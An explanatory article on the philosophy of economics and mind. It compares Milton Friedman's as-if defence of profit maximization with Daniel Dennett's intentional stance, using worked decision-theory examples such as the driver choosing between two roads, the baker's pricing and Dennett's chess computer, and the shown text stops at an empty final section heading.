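# Friedman's as-if rationality and Dennett's intentional stance

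## What it means to predict by assuming rationality

Friedman's as-if rationality and Dennett's intentional stance are both defences of predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. The economist Milton Friedman defended this method for business firms in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended it for people, animals and machines from 1971 onward, and restated his case in *True Believers* (1981). Both men held that the predictor can use the method without first finding the beliefs, or any calculation, inside the system.

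In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment. Ordinary examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

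Neither a belief nor a desire predicts much alone. Someone who believes that rain is coming will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. A person who likes getting wet may have the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella at home. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual view of how belief guides action, which is that people typically act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. So a predictor has to ascribe both beliefs and desires. To "ascribe" a belief to a system is to credit the system with it while leaving open, for now, whether the system really has it.

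### The procedure

In Dennett's method, the predictor decides to treat an object as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. The predictor then expects the object to act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The word "ought" matters because the predictor infers the beliefs from the object's situation, without surveying what it actually believes. For example, a driver who has just heard a traffic report about a jam ought to believe that there is a jam.

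Friedman's economist predicts what a firm will do in a very similar way. She supposes that its goal is to earn the highest returns it can expect, and that it knows its own costs and the demand for its product. She then works out the best action given that goal and knowledge, which is to go up to the point where a further step would add as much to costs as to revenue, and predicts that the firm will do this.

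Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, has a formula for the "best action" step when the agent is unsure how things will turn out. It needs two sets of numbers. A probability p(s) measures how likely the agent takes each possible state of the world s to be. A utility u(a, s) measures how much the agent values what happens if it does a and the state is s. The expected utility of an act is then the average of its utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

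EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

and the agent chooses the act a for which this sum is greatest. (In this form the agent's choice must not itself alter how likely the states are.)

Utility here measures preference, which need not be for money, pleasure or self-interest. A person who would rather give to charity than dine out assigns a higher utility to giving. But utilities have to record more than a ranking, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain and assigns 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice depends on the gaps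 between the utilities, so a predictor who knows only how someone ranks the outcomes may still get the choice wrong.

Philosophers mostly treat the expected utility formula as normative, meaning that it concerns how people should choose. To predict with it, one has to add the assumption that people (or firms, or clams) choose roughly that way, which is false in many real situations. Economists have nonetheless often used expected utility as a purely predictive theory, one that may predict people's choices correctly even if it misdescribes how they decide.

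Neither Friedman nor Dennett relies on this exact formula. Friedman mentions expected utility in a footnote, as one hypothesis about how people and firms rank uncertain prospects, and sets the matter aside as not basic to his argument. Dennett asks only for a little practical reasoning from the ascribed beliefs and desires, and allows that it will not always lead to a single action. The formula is still useful because it shows exactly which quantities a predictor has to supply.

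### Two roads

For example, a driver is choosing between two roads home. Road A always takes 20 minutes. Road B takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 40 if it is jammed, and she thinks the chance that it is clear is 0.6. She cares only about arriving soon, so the utility of a journey is minus the number of minutes it takes.

| | B is clear | B is jammed | Expected minutes, chance of clear 0.6 | Expected minutes, chance of clear 0.8 |
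|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Road B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 16 |

If she thinks the chance is 0.6, her expected time on road B is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 minutes, so we predict that she takes A. If she thinks the chance is 0.8, her expected time on B is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, so we predict that she takes B. The prediction switches at a chance of 2/3, where the expected time on both roads is 20 minutes.

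Here the predictor starts with a person's beliefs and desires and works out what the person will do. Very often, though, she first sees what someone does, infers what that person believes and wants, and uses this to predict what the person will do next.

Suppose an observer sees the driver take road B. One explanation is that she thinks the chance of a clear road is 0.8. Another is that she thinks it is 0.6 but enjoys the scenery on B enough to make up for 3 minutes of driving, so that B counts as 22 − 3 = 19 minutes for her, which is less than 20. Both explanations fit what she did and make her perfectly rational, as do countless others. If p is her probability that B is clear and v is what the scenery is worth to her in minutes, she takes B whenever 30p + v is more than 20, and the observer learns only that this condition holds. A driver who thinks the chances are even and values the scenery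 at 6 minutes would also take B.

The rule that utility is minus minutes was also an assumption. If a long delay would make her miss a flight, and she would drive an extra 60 minutes to avoid that, then at a chance of 0.8 the expected utility of road B is −(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = −28. She now takes A, although with the same belief she took B under the original rule.

### What choices can and cannot settle

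More observations can help distinguish the two ascriptions. Suppose that, because of roadworks, road B is now certain to take exactly 22 minutes. If the driver first took B because she thought it would probably be clear, she will now take A. If she took it because she likes the scenery, she still counts it as 19 minutes and will take B again. The ascriptions imply the same choice on the first journey but different choices on this one, so they are different hypotheses. But if she does take B, the observer learns only that something about that road is worth more than 2 minutes to her, and still can't tell what she believed on the first day.

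Friedman argues that if a hypothesis of any kind is consistent with the available evidence, so are infinitely many others. Further evidence may rule out some of them but can never leave just one, and the choice among the rest must rely on considerations such as simplicity.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, then exactly one set of probabilities fits them. One axiom, for instance, is that someone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, likes C at least as much as A. The person's preferences also fix her utilities, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. Preferences alone would then seem to determine what she believes.

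Savage's conditions are demanding, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that he needs the driver to have preferences over every possible way of pairing outcomes with states, including acts that nobody could perform. She would need a view, for example, on an option that gets her home in 10 minutes if road B is jammed and in 40 if it is clear. He also needs the value of an outcome not to depend on the state in which it occurs. This condition fails if she finds 40 minutes at a standstill worse than 40 minutes on the move and the descriptions of the outcomes leave out that difference. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory doesn't need the impossible acts, but it also doesn't guarantee a unique probability function. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely.

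In practice, the observer sees only a few choices and has no such theorem to rely on. The econometrician Charles Manski gives an example from experimental economics in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own winnings, and three care equally about both players' winnings. Within each group of three, the types differ in their beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the size of the offer.

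He then computes the best offer for each type. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are entirely selfish. These two offer half because they expect a lower offer to be refused too often. An even split therefore doesn't prove a taste for fairness. It results from both a preference and an expectation, just as the driver's turn onto road B does.

Economists usually close this gap by assuming that people's probabilities are objectively correct, which leaves only the preferences to infer. If the true chance that road B is clear is 0.6, a driver who takes it must find something about it worth more than 2 minutes. Dennett's instruction to ascribe the beliefs a system ought to have closes the gap in much the same way, though he does not present it as a solution to this problem.

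Manski finds the economists' version implausible in many settings, because a person trying to learn the true probabilities faces the same difficulties as a researcher, and researchers often fail or disagree. He proposes asking people directly how likely they think things are and combining their answers with the record of their choices. That could help with the driver, but not with clams, whose behavior Dennett also predicts by assuming rationality.

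### Is there a fact about what the driver believed?

Realism about belief is the view that there is a fact about what someone believes, whether or not an onlooker can tell. On this view, the driver either thought the chance was 0.8 or she didn't, and the difficulty of finding out is only practical. Dennett describes the plainest version of realism before giving his own view. In that version, having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is an objective matter of what is going on inside a person, about which an observer can make good guesses.

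The system might contain an internal representation, a state that stands for something and helps regulate what the system does. In the driver, this could be a stored estimate of the chance that road B is clear, which rises when she hears a good traffic report and affects which way she turns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some picture of this kind.

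Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe anything real beyond what we observe. For an instrumentalist about belief, "she thinks the chance is 0.8" is worth writing down if it helps forecast her route, and there may be no further fact for it to describe. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist, while soft ones hold that beliefs are real in the way the equator is. The equator is not a physical line on the ground, but saying that a country lies on it still tells us something true about where the country is.

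We cannot tell which of these views is right by fitting the formula to someone's choices. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that being describable by a probability function and a utility function is not the same as having them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, anyone the formula fits can also be described as someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximize expected utility. We need some further reason to think the first description is the true one.

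### Two men with different problems

Friedman and Dennett came to this method with different worries, and reading them as rivals on a single question would distort both.

In 1953, Friedman asked how to decide whether to accept an economic hypothesis. Critics had objected that businessmen do not calculate marginal costs and revenues the way economic theory seemed to assume. Friedman answered that a hypothesis should be judged by its predictions about what it is meant to explain, and that the hypothesis about firms is only that they behave as if they made these calculations. He did not need an account of what a belief is, and his essay does not offer one.

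Dennett asks what it takes for something to be a believer, not how economists should test their theories. Part of his answer is that a believer is a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. He insists that this makes belief an objective matter, although only someone who adopts the stance can discern it.

Because the two approaches share a procedure, the same three questions apply to both, and the driver on road B illustrates them. The first is what an observer claims to exist when he ascribes a belief and a goal to her. It could be a state in her head, a pattern in what she does, or nothing beyond the route she takes. The second is why the prediction should come true. She almost certainly never multiplied 0.6 by 10, so something else has to explain why her choices should come out near the answer. The third is what happens when the prediction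 fails. The observer might conclude that she was irrational on this occasion, or that the method does not work on drivers. Or he might raise the value he assigns to the scenery until the calculation matches her choice. He can always do this, and without some limit on it he could fit anything she did.

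## Friedman's as-if hypothesis

An as-if hypothesis is the claim that a system behaves as it would if it were doing something, such as maximizing profit, whether or not it actually is. Friedman defended such a hypothesis about firms in 1953. Economists had been arguing in the *American Economic Review* over the objection that managers do not really calculate marginal costs and revenues, and he complained that few of the articles on either side examined whether firms behave in the market as the theory implies.

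### Judging a hypothesis by its predictions

Friedman argues that we should reject a hypothesis if experience contradicts its predictions often, or more often than it contradicts a rival's. Otherwise we may accept it for now, with more confidence the more chances it has had to fail. He counts a claim about the past as a prediction if the person making it doesn't yet know the answer. For example, if a hypothesis implies that something happened in 1906, a search of the records can confirm or contradict it. The hypothesis must also have content, because a truism would fit any records.

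Friedman judges a theory only by its predictions about what it is meant to explain, so an economist studying prices and output should treat managers' accounts of their reasoning as evidence about something other than these. He compares questioning managers to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. He allows that the answers may suggest new hypotheses, especially where the old predictions have gone wrong.

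He then claims that, in general, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", though he adds in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions don't make a theory significant. His reason for the claim is that an important hypothesis explains much by little, which means leaving out nearly all of the circumstances. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would be unusable, because it would have to include the colour of each trader's hair and eyes, the size of his family, the chemistry of the soil, and so on without end.

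Friedman's best argument in the essay is probably his answer to critics who ask only for assumptions somewhat closer to the truth, not for details like eye colour. He asks why leaving out a businessman's costs is worse than leaving out his eye colour. The obvious answer is that costs affect his behaviour more, but we can't learn this by observing that both vary. We learn it by leaving each out and seeing how much worse our predictions become. A critic who says which omissions matter is therefore already relying on the test by prediction.

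This argument covers omissions, but not false statements. The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, rightly points out that the essay confuses the two. Every theory falls short of the whole truth because it leaves out things like hair colour, but it does not follow that a theory may also depart from "nothing but the truth" by stating, for example, that managers maximize returns when they do not. Friedman can still say that we should test false statements as we test incomplete ones, by their predictions, but the example of the wheat traders' hair doesn't support that claim.

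### The model and the rules for applying it

Friedman divides a hypothesis into an abstract model and a set of rules for using it. The model contains only the forces the theorist thinks important. It is exact and complete, so the air pressure in a vacuum is zero, not merely small. The rules specify which real things correspond to which items in the model, and in what circumstances the model is good enough.

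Friedman's simplest illustration is a chalk mark on a blackboard, where the same mark can be treated as a line, a surface or a solid depending on the purpose. We can treat it as a line if it represents a demand curve. If we are using the chalk to colour countries on a map, we have to treat the mark as a surface, because a geometric line has no width and no amount of chalk would ever fill in a country. A chalk manufacturer has to treat it as a solid, or he would conclude that no chalk ever gets used up.

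The same division applies to the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body dropped from rest falls a distance

s = ½gt²

where s is the distance in feet, t is the time in seconds, and g is about 32 feet per second per second. If we use the formula for a compact ball dropped from a roof, we are claiming that the ball falls as if it were in a vacuum. From a roof 64 feet high, for example, it should land after 2 seconds, because ½ × 32 × 2² = 64. The actual time will be very close to this, although the air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch.

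The formula for a falling body assumes a vacuum, where air pressure is zero, but the pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman says that whether 15 is close enough to zero is a foolish question by itself. The same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, and none of these numbers is large or small until we have something to compare it with. At this pressure, the formula works for a ball dropped from a roof but is wildly wrong for a feather. It can also fail for a ball at a lower pressure. Friedman considers a ball that falls from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet to a height of 20,000 feet. The air at those heights is much thinner than the air around the roof. The formula gives a time of 25 seconds and a final speed of 800 feet per second, but a real ball would take noticeably longer because air resistance stops it from gaining speed indefinitely.

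We also have to decide what counts as working, since the measured time will almost never equal the calculated time exactly. Friedman gives two standards. One is the accuracy of a rival theory that is equally acceptable on other grounds. The other applies when a more accurate theory exists but takes more resources to use. We then have to weigh the extra accuracy against the extra resources, and the answer depends on what we want the prediction for.

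The range of validity of a hypothesis is the set of circumstances in which it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. Friedman treats this range as part of the hypothesis, and as the part most likely to change with experience. On his account, "bodies fall as if in a vacuum" is incomplete without a statement of which bodies it covers, over what distances and with roughly how much error. Only testing can establish these limits.

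He even writes that "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work". This looks backwards, because air slows the feather down. He means that we can judge whether conditions are "near enough to a vacuum" only by whether the formula gives good results. That is true for someone who has only the formula, but someone who also has a theory of air resistance can work out beforehand that the formula will work badly for a feather. Friedman accepts that physicists have such a theory, though an incomplete one, and that they developed it largely by trying to explain the simple formula's errors. The rules for using a simple theory are easier to write down when a more general theory contains it.

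Friedman uses the cigarette industry to show that a model can work for one problem and fail for another. Under perfect competition, each firm is too small to affect the price and can sell as much as it likes at the going rate. He expects that treating cigarette firms as perfect competitors would give broadly correct predictions of how a permanent tax increase affects retail prices. The same model failed for price control in the Second World War. The firms' costs must have risen while the law capped their prices, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes. Instead, the firms mostly kept to the legal prices and produced substantially more. Friedman thinks they were protecting their market shares and the prestige of their brands, partly at the government's expense, because the excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost of this kind of advertising to the government.

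Friedman says that economists would doubtless have recognized in advance that the model was wrong for this problem, but he gives no rule for recognizing this. He holds that no list of rules could be complete, and that scientists learn to apply a model well only by experience. This is a fair description of how people use models, but it leaves a weak point, since an economist can always blame a failed prediction on bad judgement about where the model applies.

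### Leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman starts with falling bodies, then moves to cases where the model contains something like a mind. He invented the first of these as an analogue of hypotheses in social science. Suppose we predict the density of leaves around a tree by imagining that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given where its neighbours are. We also imagine that it knows the relevant physics and can move at once to any free position. This gives correct results in some obvious cases. Leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, if the tree is on a northern slope or something shades its south side.

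The billiard player example comes from a paper Friedman wrote with Savage in 1948. We could probably predict an expert's shots very well by supposing he knows the mathematical formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles accurately by eye, calculates very quickly and hits the ball exactly as calculated. If we ask him how he does it, he may say he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman doesn't think this counts against the hypothesis, because we trust it on the grounds that someone who could not get essentially the same results in some way would not be an expert.

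The firm is the case that he cares about. The table sets out what he claims in each one.

| Case | What Friedman asserts | What he does not assert |
|---|---|---|
| Compact ball dropped from a roof | It falls about as far in a given time as it would in a vacuum | That there is no air, or almost none |
| Leaves on a tree | Their density is the same as if each leaf sought the most sunlight | That leaves seek anything, know any physics or can change places |
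| Expert billiard player | His shots are those he would make if he knew the formulas and calculated from them | That he makes any calculations |
| Firm | In a wide range of circumstances, it acts as if it sought the highest expected returns and knew its costs and the demand | That its managers solve equations, or that the pursuit of returns is what moves them |

Suppose a baker can make a loaf for $2 and sells 120 − 20p loaves a day at a price of p dollars. Her daily profit is (p − 2)(120 − 20p), which is greatest at a price of $4, when she sells 40 loaves and earns $80. She has never worked this out, but she charges $4 because she adds $2 to the cost of every loaf. The as-if hypothesis predicts her price exactly, and her own account of how she sets it does not contradict the prediction.

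Suppose that flour becomes more expensive and a loaf now costs her $3 to make. The most profitable price is $4.50, at which she sells 30 loaves and earns $45. If she keeps to her rule, she will charge $5, sell 20 loaves and earn $40. The two hypotheses now predict different prices, so what she charges will show which is better. An economist who only wants to know whether more expensive flour raises the price of bread can use either, but if he wants to know by how much, the as-if hypothesis predicts only half of the increase she would actually make. Friedman's claim is therefore about what firms do when circumstances change, and not just a flattering description of what they already do. The example also shows that he was too quick to dismiss what businessmen say, because the baker's answer couldn't refute the hypothesis but would help an economist find where it fails.

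Friedman argues from selection that firms do behave this way, since those that stray too far from maximum returns tend not to last. He gives more weight to the long record of economists using the hypothesis without running into contradictions, though he admits that this record is extremely hard to document. By his own standard, this evidence is weak. In a footnote, he says that one critic, R. A. Lester, had cited the right kind of evidence against the theory, on how employment reacted to a German recovery plan and to changes in American minimum wages. According to Friedman, only one of the other papers in the controversy discussed that evidence.

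The economist John Kay objects to the billiards comparison. He argues that in billiards, as in business and finance, the imperfections are critical, and we can only anticipate the result if we understand them. He is clearly right about some questions. If we imagine two experts as perfect calculators, we will predict that neither ever misses, and we will have no idea who will win. Friedman could agree and say that his hypothesis is valid for predicting the direction of an ordinary shot but not the winner of a match. But then its usefulness depends on which of these we want to predict, and in business we often want to know who will win.

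### Leaving out a cause and replacing one

Friedman presents all of these cases as instances of one method, but Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, argues that they are instances of two. For the ball, we keep a real cause, gravity, and leave out others such as air resistance. For the leaves, we replace the real cause with one that does not exist. A physicist can add air resistance to the formula and predict a feather's fall more and more accurately, but adding corrections to the assumption that leaves want sunlight cannot turn it into an accurate description of real leaves.

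Mäki makes a related point about the comparison between a vacuum and profit maximization. When we assume a vacuum, we remove a force in order to study gravity by itself, but when we assume that firms maximize returns, we name the motive the theory is about. The corresponding claim in physics is that the earth pulls objects towards it, which is true. The counterpart of the vacuum would be an assumption that a manager's other motives have no strength. So the success of the formula in ordinary air shows that a theory can work despite false claims about the forces it leaves out, but not that it can work despite a false claim about its main cause.

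Whether firms are more like balls or leaves depends on the facts about managers. If managers want high returns as well as a quiet life and the respect of their neighbours, the economist has only left out some of their motives. If they instead follow habits, and competition removes those with bad habits, she has replaced the real cause with an imaginary one. Friedman leaves both possibilities open, writing that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be "anything at all", including habit or chance. Hoyningen-Huene argues that replacing the real cause is legitimate if we have reason to expect the replacement to produce the same results. He notes that physicists do this when, for some purposes, they treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, though they know that it consists of particles.

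### Why growth explains the leaves better

Friedman thinks there is a better explanation of where leaves grow than the sunlight-seeking hypothesis. Sunlight helps leaves grow, so more leaves grow or survive where there is more sun, and the result is the same as if they had moved there on purpose. He prefers this explanation because it belongs to a more general theory, not because its assumptions are more realistic. That theory covers many other phenomena, has more implications that observation could contradict, and has gone uncontradicted in a wider variety of circumstances. Its success elsewhere is therefore indirect evidence for its explanation of leaves.

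The growth explanation can also show when the sunlight-seeking hypothesis will fail. Suppose that someone turns a potted tree round so that its dense side faces north. The south side would soon be dense again if leaves could move at once to the best free position, but if the density comes from growth, this will take much longer, and until then the sunlight-seeking hypothesis will be wrong. Friedman thought that the leaves' inability to move would play no part in defining the hypothesis's range of validity, which he expected to depend on factors such as the kind of tree and the soil. The potted tree suggests that he was mistaken, since the prediction fails there because the leaves cannot move.

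Friedman still sees uses for assumptions. They are often the shortest way to state a theory. We could list the leaf density to expect for a tree in an open field, for a tree in a forest on a northern slope, and so on, but the list would never end. "Each leaf seeks the most sunlight" summarizes the list and shows how to extend it to trees we haven't yet considered. Assumptions can also be a convenient way to specify where a theory should hold, as when a physicist says that the simple formula for falling bodies is for cases where air resistance hardly matters.

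The last use of assumptions is as indirect evidence for a hypothesis. What counts as an assumption depends on the purpose, so one economist may assume a statement that someone else can test as a prediction, as Friedman illustrates with a case about pricing and antitrust law. Assumptions also show which hypotheses are related. His example is the hypothesis that employers discriminate by race or religion more where there is more monopoly, and that in competitive industries their prejudices do not affect whom they hire. An economist will find this plausible because it fits the assumption that employers pursue money single-mindedly, which has worked for her in many other problems. A sociologist, whose successful theories rest on other assumptions, will be more suspicious. Friedman thinks that neither one's evidence is conclusive, and that the decisive test is whether the hypothesis works when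 applied to discrimination.

Friedman gave this indirect evidence a good deal of weight in his own work. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, points to a passage from 1963, when Friedman and Anna Schwartz were arguing that changes in the quantity of money affect the business cycle. They imagine discovering that the production of dressmakers' pins had peaked and hit bottom before business did for ninety years. They would still not believe that pins drive the cycle. Pins are a trifling part of the economy, while money is everywhere in it, and they could think of ways a large change in the quantity of money might affect business but could think of none for pins. Someone who cared only whether a theory fits the facts would have no reason to treat the two theories differently.

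### Was Friedman an instrumentalist?

On the usual reading, Friedman was an instrumentalist, and the essay treats theories only as instruments for prediction. Lawrence Boland (2003), in *Methodological criticism vs. ideology and hypocrisy*, says that almost everyone has come to accept this reading since he argued for it in 1979, and reports that Friedman called the 1979 article "entirely correct". Hoover thinks instead that Friedman was a realist about causes who wanted to find the true mechanisms beneath the phenomena, and cites the pins and the preference for the growth explanation as evidence. Mäki argues that the essay is ambiguous and can be rewritten consistently as a realist one, but only by setting the leaves aside, because there Friedman openly refuses to choose a hypothesis on the grounds that it describes the real causes. Hoyningen-Huene considers the question misguided, since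 scientists on both sides of it use the same models in the same way. The answer does affect how far Friedman disagrees with Dennett about whether the goals we ascribe are real. If Friedman was an instrumentalist, "this firm seeks the highest returns" is only a device for forecasting prices. If he was a realist, it may be a simplified description of a motive that managers really have. The answer also affects whether he would count knowledge of how a system works as a reason to trust predictions about it in new circumstances. On either reading, hypotheses are tested by their predictions, their range of validity has to be found, and nobody who uses the sunlight hypothesis has to believe that leaves want anything.

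## Dennett's intentional stance

Friedman's economist can predict a firm's prices without asking whether the firm wants anything. Dennett uses the same kind of prediction to say what wanting and believing are. *True Believers* argues that being a believer is just being an intentional system, which is a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. ("Intentional" here describes states that are about something, as a belief can be about the milk in the fridge, and does not mean "on purpose".) On this view, believing that there is milk in the fridge is just being an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

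Dennett had been more cautious ten years earlier. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it, and that calling it one does not imply that it really has beliefs. We could call what we ascribe "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the calculation. This is close to what Friedman says about firms. By 1981 Dennett thought this wording had misled people, because it seemed to make a creature a believer for an observer who needs the stance but not for a cleverer one who doesn't. He clarified that although we are free to take the stance or not, whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

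### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The intentional stance is one of three strategies that Dennett explains with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, you would find out the machine's exact physical state and apply the laws of physics, tracing the energy from your keystrokes through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables. People usually take the physical stance towards a computer only when it has broken down for an obvious reason, such as a flood or an unplugged cable.

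From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the machine works as designed. If you have the program, you can work out the machine's move by following the instructions. You can divide the machine coarsely, into parts that generate strategies and test consequences, or more finely, into multipliers and dividers or even transistors and switches. We make most of our predictions about everyday devices this way. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

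From the intentional stance, you ignore the program as well, and assume that the machine is well designed and working properly. You ask which move would be best for it, given the rules, its goals and its information about the position. For example, you might expect it to leave your knight alone because it knows that it would lose a rook by taking the knight, and it wants to keep the rook.

| Stance | What the predictor relies on | What makes the prediction fail |
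|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine's exact state and the laws of physics | A mistake about either (and in practice the calculation is too long) |
| Design | The program, and the assumption that each part does its job | A breakdown |
| Intentional | The machine's goals and information, and the assumption that it picks the best move | A breakdown, or a weakness in the program |

Dennett advises taking the intentional stance when there is reason to think that a system is well designed and the other two stances are impractical. He wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Sometimes we have to switch to the physical stance instead, as when someone pumps an alarm clock full of liquid helium and we can no longer predict what it will do from its design. The same person can also take the intentional stance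 toward a chess computer while playing against it, the design stance while improving its program and the physical stance while repairing it.

According to Dennett (1991) in *Real Patterns*, when predictions conflict, the physical stance is more reliable than the design stance, and the design stance is more reliable than the intentional stance. But the more reliable predictions usually take far too much calculation. The intentional stance makes prediction easier by greatly reducing the possibilities. Dennett estimates that it can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves in a chess game, which would leave about four out of 40. Similarly, it cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but we may be very confident that she won't buy shares in utilities today.

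### Which beliefs and desires to ascribe

Dennett's basic rule for beliefs is to ascribe those the system ought to have. He derives a more usable rule from it, which is to ascribe belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. If a man stood by, awake, while somebody loaded a gun, we won't easily accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The condition about interests excludes truths the system has no reason to care about. Dennett says he doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, although he could easily find out if he cared.

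Under this rule we ascribe slightly too many beliefs, because people forget even important things. We also ascribe no false beliefs, though everyone has some. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool rightly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett doubts that we can count beliefs, but supposes that if we could, the rule would cover more than 90% of anyone's beliefs.

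As with beliefs, we basically ascribe the desires the system ought to have. For people, the list starts with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. We then add desires for whatever the system believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do.

Speech complicates this, because it lets people express desires that we could never have worked out from their situation, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. It also forces people to make their desires more exact than they were. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. He thinks we are used to milder demands of this sort, and that they tempt us to think of every belief and desire as a sentence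 stored in the head.

We begin by assuming that the system is ideally rational, and we revise downward as the evidence requires. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction. In practice, we need it to reach only the conclusions that bear on what it is about to do. In the 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. We ascribe to it the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. We can't predict what the mouse will do from these beliefs unless we also assume that it puts them together.

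Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person didn't hear, doesn't speak English, or cares more about something else, and only then consider whether he is irrational. This can protect the assumption of rationality for a long time, and how far it should do so is a serious problem for the method.

The word "ought" also helps when, as with the driver on road B, a choice fits many combinations of belief and desire. A man standing under a tree shows that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth, which would itself need evidence, and so on. Dennett answers that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. This gives the observer a starting point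 but no guarantee in any single case, since the man may be there because he likes the tree.

### The telephone call and the Martian

In one of Dennett's examples, an observer in Mrs Gardner's kitchen hears only her side of a telephone call. She calls the caller "dear", repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The observer predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of wine in a paper bag.

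Dennett does not spell out the reasoning, but his rules supply it:

1. The caller, presumably her husband, has just heard the request, and it concerns a dinner that matters to him. So he ought to believe that Mrs Gardner wants wine. He also ought to know what long experience has taught him, such as where he lives and which shops sell wine.
2. He ought to want the dinner to go well and to get home unhurt.
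3. If he is rational enough to combine these beliefs and desires, he will see that he has to stop at a shop before he reaches the house, and after buying the wine he will get back into the car.

The observer predicts two people by counting the caller and the boss. He doesn't need to know which shop or roads the caller will choose. The boss might cancel, or the shop might be shut. Dennett calls the prediction a bit risky but a good bet.

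He uses this example to answer an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that we would be to them what thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict everything we do by following the particles in our bodies, and can even predict the closing value of the Dow Jones share index days in advance. They never need to ascribe a belief to anyone. If being a believer means being predictable from the intentional stance, we seem to be believers only to observers as limited as we are.

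Suppose one of these Martians competes with the observer in the kitchen and makes the same prediction, but has to calculate an enormous number of events to reach it. One of them is the car slowing down at a crossing five miles from the house, which keeps it from hitting another vehicle. The observer knows nothing about this crossing. The Martian can't understand how someone with so little information could know that the person who got out of the car to buy the bottle would get back in.

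Dennett replies to Nozick that the Martian has missed something objective. In his example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and the Martian predicts every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have carried on in the same way if the broker had dialled differently or used other words, or if another person had placed the order. Someone who doesn't see this doesn't fully understand the market. Dennett compares him to a person who doesn't realize that various devices could serve as spark plugs in an engine.

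One could object that such a good physicist could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other fingers. If he did this for enough cases, he would discover that a huge variety of movements have the same effect on the market. He would then have found the pattern, and "someone ordered 500 shares" would be a short way of stating it. So the thought experiment supports the claim that the pattern is there for any observer to find. It does not show that having such a pattern in one's behaviour is all there is to believing, and that claim still rests on Dennett's definition.

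### What makes a pattern real

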